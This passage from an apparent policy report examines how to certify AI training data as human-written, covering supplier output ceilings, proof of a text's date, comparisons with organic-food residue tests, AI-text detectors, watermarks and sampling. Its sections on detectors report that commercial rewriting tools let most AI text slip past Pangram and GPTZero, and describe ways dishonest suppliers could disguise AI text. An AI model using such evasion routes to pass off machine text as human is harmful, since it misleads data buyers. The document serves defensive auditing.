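A dishonest supplier can also add AI text until it reaches the ceiling. If the 200 writers really average 500 words a day, they produce 22 million words a year. The supplier can add 22 million words of chatbot text without exceeding its limit of 44 million, so half of what it sells is AI text. To enforce a 5% tolerance this way, the certifier would have to know each supplier's true output to within about 5%, which is unrealistic. Farm yields are easier to predict because neighbouring farms share the same weather and grow the same crop.

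The audit also can't catch a writer who submits 1,000 words from a chatbot every day. If all 200 writers did this, the total would still raise no suspicion. Audits of organic food have the same weakness. The Department of Justice reports that three Nebraska farmers who supplied Constant admitted growing grain that was not organic, often because they had sprayed it with chemicals. If a farmer sprays a certified field and reports the harvest accurately, the quantities balance, and only an unusually high yield might reveal the spraying.

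A supplier can also register writers who don't exist. At 220,000 words per writer, the supplier in the example would need 346 invented writers to cover its extra 76 million words. Certifiers might catch this by adapting the organic rules for producer groups, in which many small farms share one certificate. The group must report each member's estimated yield and production area to the certifier, inspect every member each year and reconcile each member's yield with the group's sales. The certifier then inspects a sample of at least 1.4 times the square root of the number of members, or 2% of them if that is more, and must include every member it considers high-risk.

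With 346 invented writers and 200 real ones, the certifier would visit at least 33 of the 546. If it chose them at random, it would almost certainly pick at least one invented writer. A smaller fraud would be harder to catch. If only 10 of 200 writers were invented, a random sample of 20 would miss them all about a third of the time, leaving the supplier room for 2.2 million false words. The supplier could also pay real people to lend their names, so the certifier would need proof of who is writing.

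Real writers can also be counted more than once, if five suppliers each register the same freelancer and claim a full allowance. To prevent this, certifiers would have to share a register of writers. Organic oversight long lacked the equivalent data on land. In 2019 fewer than half of USDA's certifiers reported acreage for each farm, even though USDA called it a key statistic for enforcement.

Even with these gaps, the ceiling makes large-scale forgery much harder. With a ceiling of 220,000 words per person, a supplier who wants to pass off a billion words of chatbot text needs more than 4,500 names, each with a plausible identity and payment record.

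### Photographs, recordings and transcribed speech

For other media, the usefulness of a ceiling depends on how fast an honest person can work. The table again uses 200 people and 220 working days, with assumed daily rates.

| Material | Daily output per person | Yearly ceiling for 200 people |
|---|---|---|
| Written text | 1,000 words | 44 million words |
| Photographs | 500 pictures | 22 million pictures |
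| Recorded speech | 4 hours | 176,000 hours |
| Transcripts of that speech | 36,000 words | about 1.6 billion words |

A ceiling on how many photographs one person could have taken would catch very little, because a camera that takes ten pictures a second can produce 500 in under a minute. An inspector would learn more by comparing times and places. If one photographer is credited with pictures taken in Lagos and Oslo an hour apart, at least one record is wrong. Ceilings suit drawings and paintings better, since an illustrator may need hours or days for each one.

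The amount of speech a person can record is limited because an hour of talking takes an hour. Inspectors could look for one speaker in two recordings that overlap in time, and compare the total hours of audio with studio bookings. A studio with ten rooms open eight hours a day can record at most 17,600 hours in 220 days. An hour-long recording of two people talking should count as one hour of audio, even though both were working.

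Transcripts need a separate limit because people speak much faster than they write. At 150 words a minute, an hour of speech yields about 9,000 words, and a speaker takes about seven minutes to say the 1,000 words a writer produces in a day. A supplier selling 120 million words of transcripts should therefore be able to show about 13,300 hours of recordings. If it has only 5,000 hours, the speakers would have had to average 400 words a minute.

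A supplier could make the hours of audio match the number of words by using a cheap speech generator or paying someone to read chatbot text aloud. The inspector would therefore also need evidence that the conversations took place, such as a call centre's phone bills, and would have to check whether speakers were reading from a script.

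## Using dates as proof: text from before generative AI

Phone bills and studio bookings help an inspector check what people produce now, but for older material a supplier may need to prove only the date. A newspaper report that existed in 2009 cannot have come from a chatbot, even if nobody knows who wrote it and no drafts survive.

The certifier has to choose a cutoff date. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but some customers had paid access to an earlier OpenAI model from 2020. The end of 2021 is a reasonable compromise, since Visokay and colleagues estimate that the AI share of web pages was close to zero until 2022. Burden and colleagues suggest that data from 2024 might still be clean enough to store, hoping that software will later remove the cruder AI text. That may be good enough for a reserve, but 2024 web pages would probably exceed a 5% tolerance.

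### Old steel and vintage wine

People often compare text from before generative AI to steel made before the first nuclear explosions in 1945. Steelmaking uses large amounts of air or oxygen, which carried radioactive dust after the explosions, so builders of sensitive radiation detectors looked for older steel, notably from sunken ships. The programmer and artist Kyle McDonald applied the idea to training data on December 5, 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, according to *Why Pre-AI Content Could Become Media’s Most Valuable Asset* (2025).

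Low-background steel matters less than the popular story suggests. Lab News' *Lab Babble* points out that scientists need little of it, that one battleship could make a lot of Geiger counters, and that modern steelmaking produces clean metal anyway. AI developers, by contrast, need trillions of words, and newer text contains a growing mix of human and AI writing every year. A laboratory can measure whether steel is radioactive, but a buyer of old text has to rely on records.

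In that respect, a wine's vintage is a closer comparison. EU rules let a winery print a year on the label if at least 85% of the grapes came from that year's harvest. Drinkers can't reliably taste the year, so the claim depends on records growers made at the time.

### Dates that the seller controls

Anyone can put any date on a web page. A forger could ask a chatbot for 200 essays today, post them on a blog and date them 2014. Dates on honest sites can mislead too. Internet Archive's *Digital archives* (2024) describes an article that the New York Times revised without saying so, leaving the original date in place. Readers could see the change only because the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores copies of web pages, had captured earlier versions. A developer who scraped the article after the revision would have collected newer text under the older date.

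Patent examiners constantly have to establish when something was published, because an invention isn't new if someone has already described it in public. In *Establishing the publication date*, the European Patent Office tells them to check first whether a stated date is correct, and then whether the content was public on that date. An older edition explains that websites are easy to update and that most keep no archive of what they previously displayed. According to xepc.eu's *Publication date*, a digest of the case law, the standard of proof is the "balance of probabilities".

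A copy made by a third party is much better evidence, because a forger cannot go back to 2014 and have a stranger copy a page that didn't exist. Common Crawl's old snapshots are particularly useful, since they were released in dated batches and many research groups downloaded them at the time. To insert an essay now, a forger would have to change all those copies.

A copy in a single web archive is not enough to prove a text's date. Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025), in *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, studied eight web archives and found that all had weaknesses that could let a site's owner falsify its archived record. A certifier should also look for a matching copy from an unrelated holder.

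A capture proves only that a page existed by that date, and the page may be older. A certifier can accept a page written in 2011 and first captured by Common Crawl in 2016, recording 2016 as its date, but would have to reject the same page if the first capture was in 2024. This rule probably excludes a lot of human writing from small sites that crawlers rarely visit.

Other records can help date some pages that have no reliable date of their own. The EPO's *Disclosures which have no date or an unreliable date* lists edit histories such as Wikipedia's, the timestamps that forum software adds to messages, copies on mirror sites, and the date a search engine indexed a page. Search engines index a page after it is published, so the indexing date can only make the page seem newer than it is. When examiners find no other evidence, they can use only the date they retrieved the page, which is a sensible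 default for training data too.

### Books, databases and timestamps

Printed books are harder to backdate. Many countries require publishers to deposit new books in a national library, which keeps its own record of what arrived, so a forger would have to plant a physical book and change the catalogue. According to Mondaq, a legal news service, patent lawyers sometimes need a library copy with a date stamp to prove when a publication was available.

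Catalogue dates can still be wrong. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model on English text dated 1700 to 1913, yet its answers referred to the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both answers to series catalogued under the year they began, which had let in much later volumes. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) had a similar problem with a model meant to have no information from after 1930, because some documents had the wrong date and some old books had later introductions and footnotes.

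Such mistakes are serious for historians but mostly harmless for a 2021 cutoff, because people also wrote the volume from 1964. The greater risk comes when a library converts scanned pages to text. Optical character recognition (OCR) software often garbles old print. Levine and colleagues found that newer systems built on AI models are more accurate but tend to insert modern facts. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Common Corpus*, describe an AI model that corrects OCR errors in their open collection of training text. They report that it is generally faithful but can act as a "synthetic rewriting tool" on badly damaged passages. A passage from 1880 that a model rewrote in 2025 should count as text from 2025. A certifier therefore needs the dates of both the book and its transcription, and access to the scan or the uncorrected text.

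A newspaper's database usually records when staff created and changed each article. But the publisher controls the database and profits from selling the archive, and a move to new software can reset thousands of dates. An inspector could pick 300 articles at random and check them against bound print editions or copies sent to other companies at the time. If all 300 dates match, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the archive's dates are wrong.

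Trusted timestamps are the most precise evidence, but almost no old text has them. The owner sends a file's hash to a timestamping service, which adds the current time and signs the result. This proves that the file existed by then, provided that nobody has stolen the service's key and its staff haven't backdated anything. A stamp from December 2026 can't show that a file existed in 2015. Publishers should still stamp their old archives now, because a 2026 stamp would make it possible to detect backdated articles added in 2030.

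### Old text that no person wrote

Older kinds of software produced some of the text from before 2022. Websites published machine translations, spammers used programs that swapped words for synonyms, and companies filled templates with sports results and share prices. Langlais and colleagues cite earlier research showing that many multilingual datasets contained less than 50% usable text, and that 15 sources had none.

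Their own collection includes template text, which they made by converting Wikidata, a public database of facts, into lines such as "Franz Liszt country of citizenship Kingdom of Hungary". Volunteers supplied many of the facts, but a program assembled the lines.

Old template text cannot pass on a chatbot's habits, but it still doesn't meet the definition of human-origin data. A certifier could presume that text from before the cutoff is human and list the exceptions, such as translated versions of multilingual sites, bulk exports from databases, and groups of pages that differ by only a few words, which deduplication software already finds. Any exceptions it missed would count towards the tolerance.

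### How much dated text exists

The largest well-documented book collection comes from Harvard's library. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) published the text of 983,004 public-domain volumes that the library had digitised with Google. Two broader collections, Common Corpus and the Common Pile, contain only public-domain or openly licensed material. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled the Common Pile from 30 sources and describe it in *The Common Pile v0.1*.

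| Collection | Size | Period | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional Books | 242 billion tokens | 60% from 1820–1920 | Noncommercial at launch, and users give contact details |
| Common Corpus | About 2 trillion tokens | Earlier than 1800 to at least 2024 | Public domain or open licences |
| Common Pile | 8 terabytes | From at least 1782 to late 2024 | Public domain or open licences |
| Internet Archive web captures | Over 900 billion pages in January 2025 | 1996 onwards | Free to view, but site owners generally keep copyright |

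The collections overlap. Harvard's books supplied 97.7% of the text that Luo and colleagues used and part of what Levine and colleagues used. Both open collections also contain material from after 2022. Kandpal and colleagues left out datasets generated by language models, but their web pages could still include AI text. A buyer would have to filter by date, and Common Corpus helps by listing the year of creation for its historical documents.

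Kandpal and colleagues also describe "license laundering", in which someone reposts a copyrighted work under a false open licence. They therefore accepted only sources where they were confident the copyright holder had supplied the licence. A certifier could likewise accept dates only from people or institutions that held the text at the time.

Levine and colleagues have collected 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 and think they can find well over a trillion. Allowing for overlap and recent material, a rough guess is that two to three trillion tokens of text from before 2022 are openly available. Langlais and colleagues report that recent models trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens, so the open text would supply 6% to 21% of such a run. Models also learn less from old scans. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, training on raw OCR text gave 30% of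 the performance of training on human transcriptions, and about 70% after simple cleaning.

Newspaper archives could add a lot of text. A daily paper that printed 100,000 words a day for fifty years would have an archive of about 1.8 billion words, or 2.4 billion tokens. A thousand such archives would hold slightly more text than Common Corpus. Publishers own most of the recent material and set the terms for using it. Old web pages are even more plentiful, but site owners are closing them to AI companies. Langlais and colleagues cite an estimate that terms of service now restrict crawling for 45% of C4, a widely used collection of web text.

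### A right of access to old data

Burden and colleagues are concerned about who holds the uncontaminated data. Companies that collected web data before 2022 have training sets that newcomers can no longer assemble. Email, messaging and storage services also hold years of writing that never appeared on the public web. The established AI companies sell the tools that contaminate newer data, so their success makes their older data more valuable.

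They conclude that EU competition law offers newcomers little help. Authorities can ban exclusive data contracts or attach conditions to a merger, but most disputes would fall under the rules on abuse of a dominant position. A newcomer would have to show that the holder dominates a market and harms competition by refusing access without a good reason. Such cases are slow, and start-ups that depend on venture capital rarely base their plans on suing a much larger company. Germany introduced a rule for data access in 2021, but it has not yet proved effective.

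One proposal would require holders of large uncontaminated datasets to share them with anyone who can show a need, at a price based on reasonable costs. Owners of patents that are essential to an industry standard already license them on similar terms. A "data trustee", perhaps an international organisation, could store the data and collect more, and a global fund could pay some of the royalties to the main contributors. Sensitive data could stay with its holder through federated learning, in which a model trains on the holder's computers and only the changes to the model are shared. Outsiders couldn't read that text, so they would rely even more on a certificate of its date.

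A trustee would also concentrate the data in one place. Burden and colleagues acknowledge that someone could hack the trustee, or leak or deliberately contaminate its data, and that the trustee would have to stay trustworthy for decades. Kirchner and colleagues recount that attackers stole 31 million login credentials from the Internet Archive in October 2024.

Copyright is a separate obstacle, because the company that holds an essay often doesn't own the rights to it. Rosati, a copyright scholar, finds that no exception in EU or UK law fully covers AI training on protected works, so licensing looks unavoidable without new legislation. The proposal is hardest to reconcile with privacy when it involves the most exclusive data, such as private email. People who wrote emails in 2012 did not expect a competitor of their email provider to train AI on those messages.

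The need for compulsory access also varies by source. Anyone can download Common Crawl's old snapshots, and the experiments on mixed data suggest that a developer can tolerate some AI text. The need is greater for digitised books and news archives that one AI company has exclusive access to, though a ban on exclusive contracts might be enough there.

### A stock that ages

An archive that stops in 2021 has nothing about later elections, medicines or programming tools. Models trained on historical text are an extreme case of this problem. Levine and colleagues trained one model on pre-1931 text and another on web text, using the same design and amount of computing. The pre-1931 model did about as well as the web model on basic language and number tasks but much worse on knowledge. Removing questions that made no sense from a 1930 perspective roughly halved the overall gap.

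Luo and colleagues call historical text "finite and non-renewable". The accessible part can still grow as libraries scan more books and copyrights expire, but the supply of old web text shrinks as pages disappear. Kirchner and colleagues cite a study in which almost a quarter of links to COVID-19 dashboards had broken within a year or two.

The stock is also concentrated in a few languages. English, German and French make up about 75% of the tokens in Harvard's books. The collection covers more than 250 languages, but only 17 have more than a billion tokens each. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a collection of Polish from before 1918, has 3.1 billion words, equal to roughly 4% of the English in Harvard's books after converting words to tokens.

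Standard cleaning can make this worse. Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026) note in *Institutional Books — Enriched Text* that keeping only English would discard half of Harvard's collection. Their new version labels each paragraph's language and marks duplicates without deleting them. It also separates the main text from introductions and indexes, so a certifier could give a modern foreword its own date. For languages with few old books, a dated archive can supply only a small part of what a developer needs, and the certifier will have to rely more on new writing.

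### What a certificate of date should contain

Suppose the trade magazine that published the consultant's article on water prices also sells its archive, including an article from March 2018. A certificate for the 2018 article could read as follows.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Text covered | Hashes of the captured text and of the file for sale |
| Latest possible date | April 14, 2018 |
| Main evidence | A Common Crawl capture made on that date |
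| Independent support | A library's stamped copy of the printed issue |
| Changes since then | Removal of menus and adverts, with the program's version |
| Exceptions checked | Not a machine translation, template or database export |
| Issued by | The certifier's name, signature and date of inspection |

The magazine's own publication date could also appear, labelled as coming from the seller. For a scanned book, the entry on changes would name the OCR software, its date and any AI correction. A certificate for a whole archive would list the documents, their evidence and how many dates the inspector checked.

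The certificate should state that the text existed by April 14, 2018, and present human authorship as an inference from that date. It would not need to expire, but the certifier should withdraw it if someone shows that the capture or the library record was false.

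## Testing the product: residue tests, origin tests and AI detectors

A date can show that a text is human-made only if the text predates AI text generators. For newer text, a buyer might want to test the words themselves, as a laboratory tests fruit for pesticide. Food certifiers have long used such tests, which catch some kinds of cheating but not others.

### What a pesticide test can find

US law has called for periodic testing of organic food since 1990, but many certifiers tested only when they suspected a problem. Government auditors visited four certifiers for a 2010 report and found that none tested routinely. Since January 2013, USDA's *National Organic Program; Periodic Residue Testing* (2012) has required every certifier to test samples from at least 5% of its operations each year. The certifier chooses the operations and can sample soil, water or leaves before harvest as well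 as the finished crop.

While it prepared the rule, the department piloted testing on food already in shops. USDA's *Pesticide Residue Testing of Organic Produce* (2012) reports that staff bought 571 samples of six organic fruits and vegetables between October 2010 and January 2011, and a laboratory tested them for 195 pesticides. It found none in 57% of the samples. Another 39% had traces below the limit for organic food, which is 5% of the amount the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tolerates in ordinary food, so 96% complied. The other 21 samples broke the organic rule, though none exceeded the EPA's limit for ordinary food. Thirteen of the 21 were bell peppers, and USDA suspected that some were ordinary peppers with an organic label.

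The 5% allowance covers only accidental contact. A farmer who deliberately sprays a banned pesticide breaks the rules however little residue remains, but a laboratory test shows only how much residue there is, not how it got there. Three apple samples in the pilot contained traces of an insecticide that had probably drifted from neighbouring orchards. Other apples had picked up fungicides in packing sheds. Many potatoes contained a chemical that stops non-organic potatoes from sprouting in storage and can stay active for six months.

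The amount of residue on organic food can suggest how it got there. *Perspective on Dietary Risk Assessment of Pesticide Residues in Organic Food* (Benbrook and Baker, 2014) examines 1,090 findings of residue in organic food from 2002 to 2011. About 15% were old contaminants that remain in the soil, such as DDT, 29% were chemicals used after harvest, and 22% were pesticides that organic farmers are allowed to use. The paper compares each of the remaining residues with the average in ordinary crops that contained the same pesticide. A residue below a tenth of that average suggests drift or some other accident, while one above the average suggests that someone sprayed the crop. The paper concludes that fraud appears to be rare.

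That conclusion covers only cheating that leaves a pesticide behind. Corn grown with synthetic fertiliser would have passed the pilot's tests, because none of the 195 substances was a fertiliser. A pesticide can also break down before anyone takes a sample. Most farms go untested in any given year. If certifiers picked 5% at random each year, a farm would have a 60% chance of going ten years without a test.

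Certifiers' choice of which operations to test may be worse than random. The National Organic Standards Board's *Residue Testing for a Global Supply Chain* (2025), a discussion paper from USDA's advisory board, notes that testing finds few violations, probably because certifiers are allowed to pick any operation they like. Certifiers pay for the tests, so they have a reason to pick farms that are nearby and cheap to test. One participant told the board that his certifier had tested only its domestic clients. The board is considering a rule requiring certifiers to choose operations by risk. A data certifier that had to pay for every test would also be tempted to pick the suppliers that are cheapest to test. It should start instead with suppliers whose output has suddenly jumped.

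Thresholds can be unfair as well. Where the EPA has set no tolerance for a pesticide on a particular crop, certifiers use a default limit of 0.01 parts per million. Broccoli may contain only that much of one common fungicide, while organic cucumbers from the next field may contain up to 0.5 parts per million, even though both farmers could have done everything right and suffered the same drift. A single threshold for AI text can be unfair in the opposite way, because some kinds of human writing look much more like a model's than others.

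### Tests for a place of origin

Laboratories test products with protected names for traces of where they came from. Many elements come in slightly heavier and lighter forms, called isotopes. Rain that falls far inland or high in the mountains usually contains less of the heavy forms of hydrogen and oxygen. Vines take up this water and cows drink it, so wine and milk contain faint traces of their origin. Carbon isotopes show roughly how much maize the cows ate. A laboratory can compare cheese sold as Parmigiano Reggiano with genuine samples, even when the cheese is grated.

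Nitrogen isotopes can hint at whether a crop was grown with synthetic fertiliser, which a pesticide test doesn't detect. Synthetic fertiliser gets its nitrogen from the air, and manure usually has more of the heavier isotope. But clover and beans also take nitrogen from the air, and organic farmers plant them for that reason, so the isotope test isn't conclusive.

DNA tests identify a species, a breed or a plant variety. The Italian PDO Mozzarella di Bufala Campana must be made from buffalo milk, and a DNA test can detect cow's milk in it. The test cannot show that the buffalo lived inside the protected area or that the cheesemaker followed the specified method. Isotope tests cannot show which side of the boundary a farm is on either, since a farm one kilometre outside gets the same rain as one just inside.

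Isotope tests also need genuine samples for comparison. Weather shifts the isotope ratios from year to year, so the EU keeps a databank of measurements from authentic wines and adds to it each harvest. AI detectors need similar updates because each new model writes a little differently. They also can't rely on a physical trace like the one a mountain pasture leaves in milk, because a person and a model can write the same sentence.

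### How AI detectors work

Most commercial detectors, including the widely used Pangram and GPTZero, are trained classifiers. Their developers collect a large number of texts known to be human or AI-generated and train a model to tell them apart. The model gives each new text a score, often between 0 and 1. The user chooses a threshold and treats every text that scores above it as AI-generated. Lowering the threshold catches more AI text but also wrongly flags more human writing.

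Likelihood-based tests need no training examples. Language models generate text by choosing probable words, so another model tends to assign their text a higher probability than it assigns a person's. The test measures that probability, sometimes by comparing the probabilities from two models. In principle, the test should work on text from a previously unseen model.

Two likelihood-based AI detectors worked badly on text from recent models in a test by Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?* They had AI models rewrite passages by US government agencies in a stereotyped "AI" style, then measured how often a detector gave a random AI passage a higher AI score than a random human one. Guessing would get this right 50% of the time. On rewrites by 2026 models, the two detectors managed 37% and 39%, so they usually rated the AI passage as more human. There were only 38 such rewrites,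 and their unusual style makes them a poor sample of everyday AI text, but a certifier could hardly rely on a test that can get the ranking backwards.

A buyer could also ask a general-purpose model whether a text is AI-generated. Wang and colleagues' best detector was such a model. It got 94% of the comparisons right across the full set of 92 passages, but at its standard threshold it labelled 24% of the human originals as AI. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, flagged as AI 47% of research abstracts published between 2013 and 2015, before modern chatbots existed. A buyer who relied on its answers would have thrown away almost half of a genuine collection.

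Naming the particular model that wrote a text is harder than telling human from AI text. Armstrong, whose experiment on selecting training data came up earlier, also trained classifiers to tell seven models apart by their writing about financial risk. The best-known type of classifier identified the right model 98.7% of the time. Accuracy fell to 53% after another model had paraphrased the text, and to 29% after a rewrite in the style of company filings. The classifier could decline to answer when its confidence was low, but it still named the wrong model with high confidence for 41% of the restyled texts. Because traits can pass from one model to another through generated data, a developer may want to keep its own chatbot's output out of post-training. It could not count on such a classifier to find that output.

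Armstrong's detectors separated human from AI text almost perfectly, even after rewriting. But the human texts were all paragraphs from company filings and the AI texts were all summaries, so the detectors may have learned to tell filings from summaries.

### No errors on 400 texts, and 96% missed after rewriting

Two 2026 studies of the AI detectors Pangram and GPTZero seem to contradict each other. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos tested them on 200 human-written and 200 AI-generated texts, including news articles, Wikipedia pages and Reddit posts, and neither detector made a mistake. Karr and colleagues found that both missed more than nine in ten AI texts under some conditions.

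Karr and colleagues started with 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. About half dated from 2013 to 2015 and the rest from 2023 to 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced three new versions of each. For the lightest edit, it improved the prose using only the abstract. For the second, it also used the full article, and for the heaviest, it wrote a new abstract from the article alone. The researchers then put the texts through a commercial rewriting tool marketed as a way to get past detectors, and tested everything again.

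| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Published abstracts, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| Published abstracts, 2023–25 | 15% | 9% |
| Lightly edited by a model, 2013–15 | 64% | 38% |
| Lightly edited by a model, 2023–25 | 80% | 49% |
| Written by a model from the article | 97% | 84–85% |
| Any AI version after commercial rewriting | 2–3% | 4% |

The studies agree where they tested the same thing. Both found no false positives on human text from before chatbots, and Pangram caught nearly all unedited model text. The errors come from model text that a person edited and human text that a model edited. The test of 400 texts contained little of either, so it measured the easiest case.

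Allaham and Diakopoulos also ran a harder test on 105 recent articles from seven websites that journalists had reported as AI-written. Pangram missed 33 of them and GPTZero missed 32, or about 31% each. Some of these articles may have had human authors, which would make the detectors look worse than they are. Using both detectors would still have missed 23 articles, or 22%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would have missed the same article only about 10 times.

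A university and a data certifier would also read Karr and colleagues' results differently. Karr and colleagues call the high flag rate on light edits a false alarm, because many universities let students polish their prose with AI. But under the definition proposed earlier for training data, a document does not qualify if a model reworded more than a trivial part of it. The prompt for the light edits asked for better prose and at least some changes, so most of the edited texts probably fail that definition. For a certifier, Pangram's flags on these texts are mostly correct, and its error is passing the other 20% to 36%.

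Rewriting tools are the larger problem, because a dishonest supplier can buy one as easily as a student can. They also introduce errors. Wang and colleagues tested 11 commercial tools on 20 texts that contained numbers, names or quotations. Each tool changed or dropped at least one of these details in 35% to 65% of the texts. Many of the changes affected quoted phrases, but 10 of the 11 tools also altered numbers or names in at least a fifth of the texts. The AI text most likely to get past a filter is therefore also less accurate than ordinary AI text.

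### Scoring a whole collection at once

To judge a supplier's lot, a certifier may need to know only how many of its documents are AI-generated, not which ones. The correction that Visokay and colleagues applied to web pages also works here. Suppose a detector flags 60 of 2,000 randomly chosen documents, or 3%. If its false positive rate is 1% and its detection rate is 97%, the corrected share is about 2.1%. Allowing only for sampling error, the true share is between about 1.3% and 2.9%, safely under a 5% tolerance, even though the certifier cannot tell which of the 60 flags are wrong.

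Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, assess whole collections instead of judging single documents. Their software measures how varied a collection's vocabulary is, how quickly rare phrases drop away, and how far three small language models disagree about how predictable each text is. They expect the models to disagree less about AI text. The software then calculates how much the collection differs from a reference sample of text written before generative AI. Errors on single documents should average out in a large collection.

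Their tests were small, and the most useful result concerns calibration. They aimed for a false positive rate of 5%, but the software at first wrongly flagged 21% of legal, clinical and encyclopedic text, which is naturally repetitive. They had set the threshold from the same 15 documents that served as the reference. When they set it from a separate pool of 100 documents for each type of writing, the rate fell to about 4%. Most of the test documents came from templates, so the figures for real contracts or medical notes could differ.

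Myakala and colleagues also tried removing the most suspicious pieces from a collection that was 70% AI text. Once they had removed 75% of the pieces, they were deleting human facts they wanted to keep. The software is also slow: a trillion tokens would take some 400 to 800 years on one processor core, though graphics chips should cut this a lot, and so would running the three models only on borderline pieces. Most importantly, they assume that nobody is trying to cheat the test. That is reasonable for much of a web crawl, but not for a supplier who gets paid for passing.

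### Watermarks, logs and marking laws

An AI company can make its own output easier to recognise by adding a watermark. In one common design for text, the software uses a secret key to split the possible next words into two halves at every step, then nudges the model towards one half. Readers don't notice the change, but someone with the key can check for the watermark by counting how many words fall in the favoured half.

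Short passages don't contain enough word choices to carry a reliable watermark. Suppose a watermark favours certain words, which make up about 50% of a person's words by chance and 60% of a watermarked model's. A marked passage of 200 words would have about 120 favoured words, and a human one about 100. About one in 350 human passages would reach 120 by chance, which is too many for a collection of a billion documents. In 800 words, the marked text would have about 480, and about one in 100 million human texts would reach that number.

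Since August 2, 2026, EU law has required AI providers to mark the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate in a form that software can read. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that the grace period for systems already on the market ended on December 2. Fines run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice sets out ways to comply, and Jones Day, in *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance.

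*The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports Anthropic's announcement that future Claude models will watermark their text. The mark does not identify the user or the conversation. Other companies that signed the code will use their own marks. Some critics object that a watermark must make writing worse because it influences word choice. A co-chair of the group that drafted the code replied that quality suffers only in texts shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 words.

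Since September 2025, China has required AI providers to put a visible label on much AI-generated content and a hidden label naming the provider in the file's metadata. Platforms must look for the hidden label when users upload files. A provider may supply a copy without the visible label if the user asks, but must then keep a record for at least six months. Like a C2PA manifest, the hidden label is lost when someone scrapes only the words.

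A watermark in a long document gives a certifier strong evidence of AI text. It also fits the definition well, because the mark comes from the model's choice of words. A model that only corrects three commas makes few such choices, so its mark should be faint.

Finding no watermark means much less than finding one. Most AI text from 2022 to mid-2026 has none, people can run open models without one, and rewriting can remove it. Detecting a company's watermark also requires that company's detector, and *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) argues that most people cannot access those detectors. A certifier would have to negotiate access with every large provider. It could offer them help in return, since they want to keep AI text out of their own training data.

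Providers could also log what their models write and let certifiers check documents against the log. Any edit would change a hash of the whole document, so the log would need fingerprints of many short, overlapping phrases. This would work on text too short for a watermark to be detected. But it would identify only text from companies that kept logs. Many users would also reasonably object to a permanent record, because people paste private letters and medical notes into chatbots.

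### Images and music

Image detectors look for traces that generators leave in the pixels. Websites compress and resize nearly every picture they receive, which weakens the traces, so a detector that does well on original files may do worse on scraped copies. A certifier should test the detector on files as the supplier will deliver them.

Photographs can also offer physical evidence. Every camera sensor has tiny flaws that leave a faint, fixed pattern in its pictures. An examiner who has the camera, or enough other photographs from it, can check a new picture for the same pattern. Like an isotope test, this check relies on a trace from a physical object. It doesn't work on drawings, and a photograph of an AI-generated image on a screen can pass it, just as such a photograph can carry a valid camera signature.

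Music services already run detectors on a large scale. The streaming service Deezer reported in October 2026 that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on its busiest days. It labels them and keeps them out of its recommendations. These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams, and in 2025 as many as 85% of those streams were fraudulent, mostly generated by people using software to play tracks and collect royalties.

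A developer who bought a random sample of recent uploads could therefore get a collection that was half AI-generated music, while one who sampled by number of plays would get very little of it. Deezer's figures cover only fully AI-generated tracks. A song with human vocals over generated instruments is like the polished essay, and a certifier would need a rule for it as well as a test.

### What a filter leaves behind

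Suppose 240 of a developer's 1,000 web documents are AI text, about the share that Visokay and colleagues measured in August 2026. A filter with a 97% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate removes 233 of the AI documents and 8 of the 760 human ones. About 7 AI documents and 752 human ones remain, so the AI share falls from 24% to 0.9%. Both rates are realistic for untouched text. Pangram caught 97% of the abstracts that a model wrote from scratch, and it flagged none of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which is consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 1%.

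Suppose a rewriting tool has processed a fifth of the AI documents, and 96% of those pass. Then 46 AI documents get through from that group alone.

| Assumption about the 240 AI documents | AI documents left | Human documents left | AI share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| All came straight from a model | 7 | 752 | 0.9% |
| A fifth went through a rewriting tool | 52 | 752 | 6.4% |
| The filter misses 31%, as on the reported AI websites | 75 | 752 | 9.1% |

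Once such a tool has rewritten more than about one AI document in seven, the filtered collection exceeds a 5% tolerance for AI text. This happens even though the filter still removes most of the AI text, including more than three quarters of it when a fifth has been rewritten. Nobody has measured how much of the AI text on the web has been rewritten this way. The proportion is probably low, because most people who publish AI text have no reason to hide it from a developer's filter. Suppliers who sell AI text as human-made have a strong reason, so a filter that cleans a web crawl fairly well could fail completely on text bought from a supplier.

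### How many samples a certifier needs

Checking every document in a large lot is expensive, so a certifier can check a sample instead. If 1% of a lot is AI text, the chance that 299 randomly chosen documents contain none of it is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. A certifier who checks 299 documents and finds them all human can state with 95% confidence that less than 1% of the lot is AI text. For a 5% tolerance, 59 clean documents are enough. The required sample hardly depends on the size of the lot, so 299 documents are sufficient for a million articles or a billion.

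This reasoning assumes that the test never misses AI text. At a detection rate of 97%, the certifier would need 308 documents instead of 299. At the 69% rate Pangram achieved on the reported AI websites, it would need 436. If a supplier had rewritten all its AI text and the test caught only 4% of it, the number would rise to about 7,500, and 299 clean results would support only the claim that less than a quarter of the lot is AI text. A buyer who saw only the sample size and the number of flags could not tell this certificate from one based on a test that caught all AI text.

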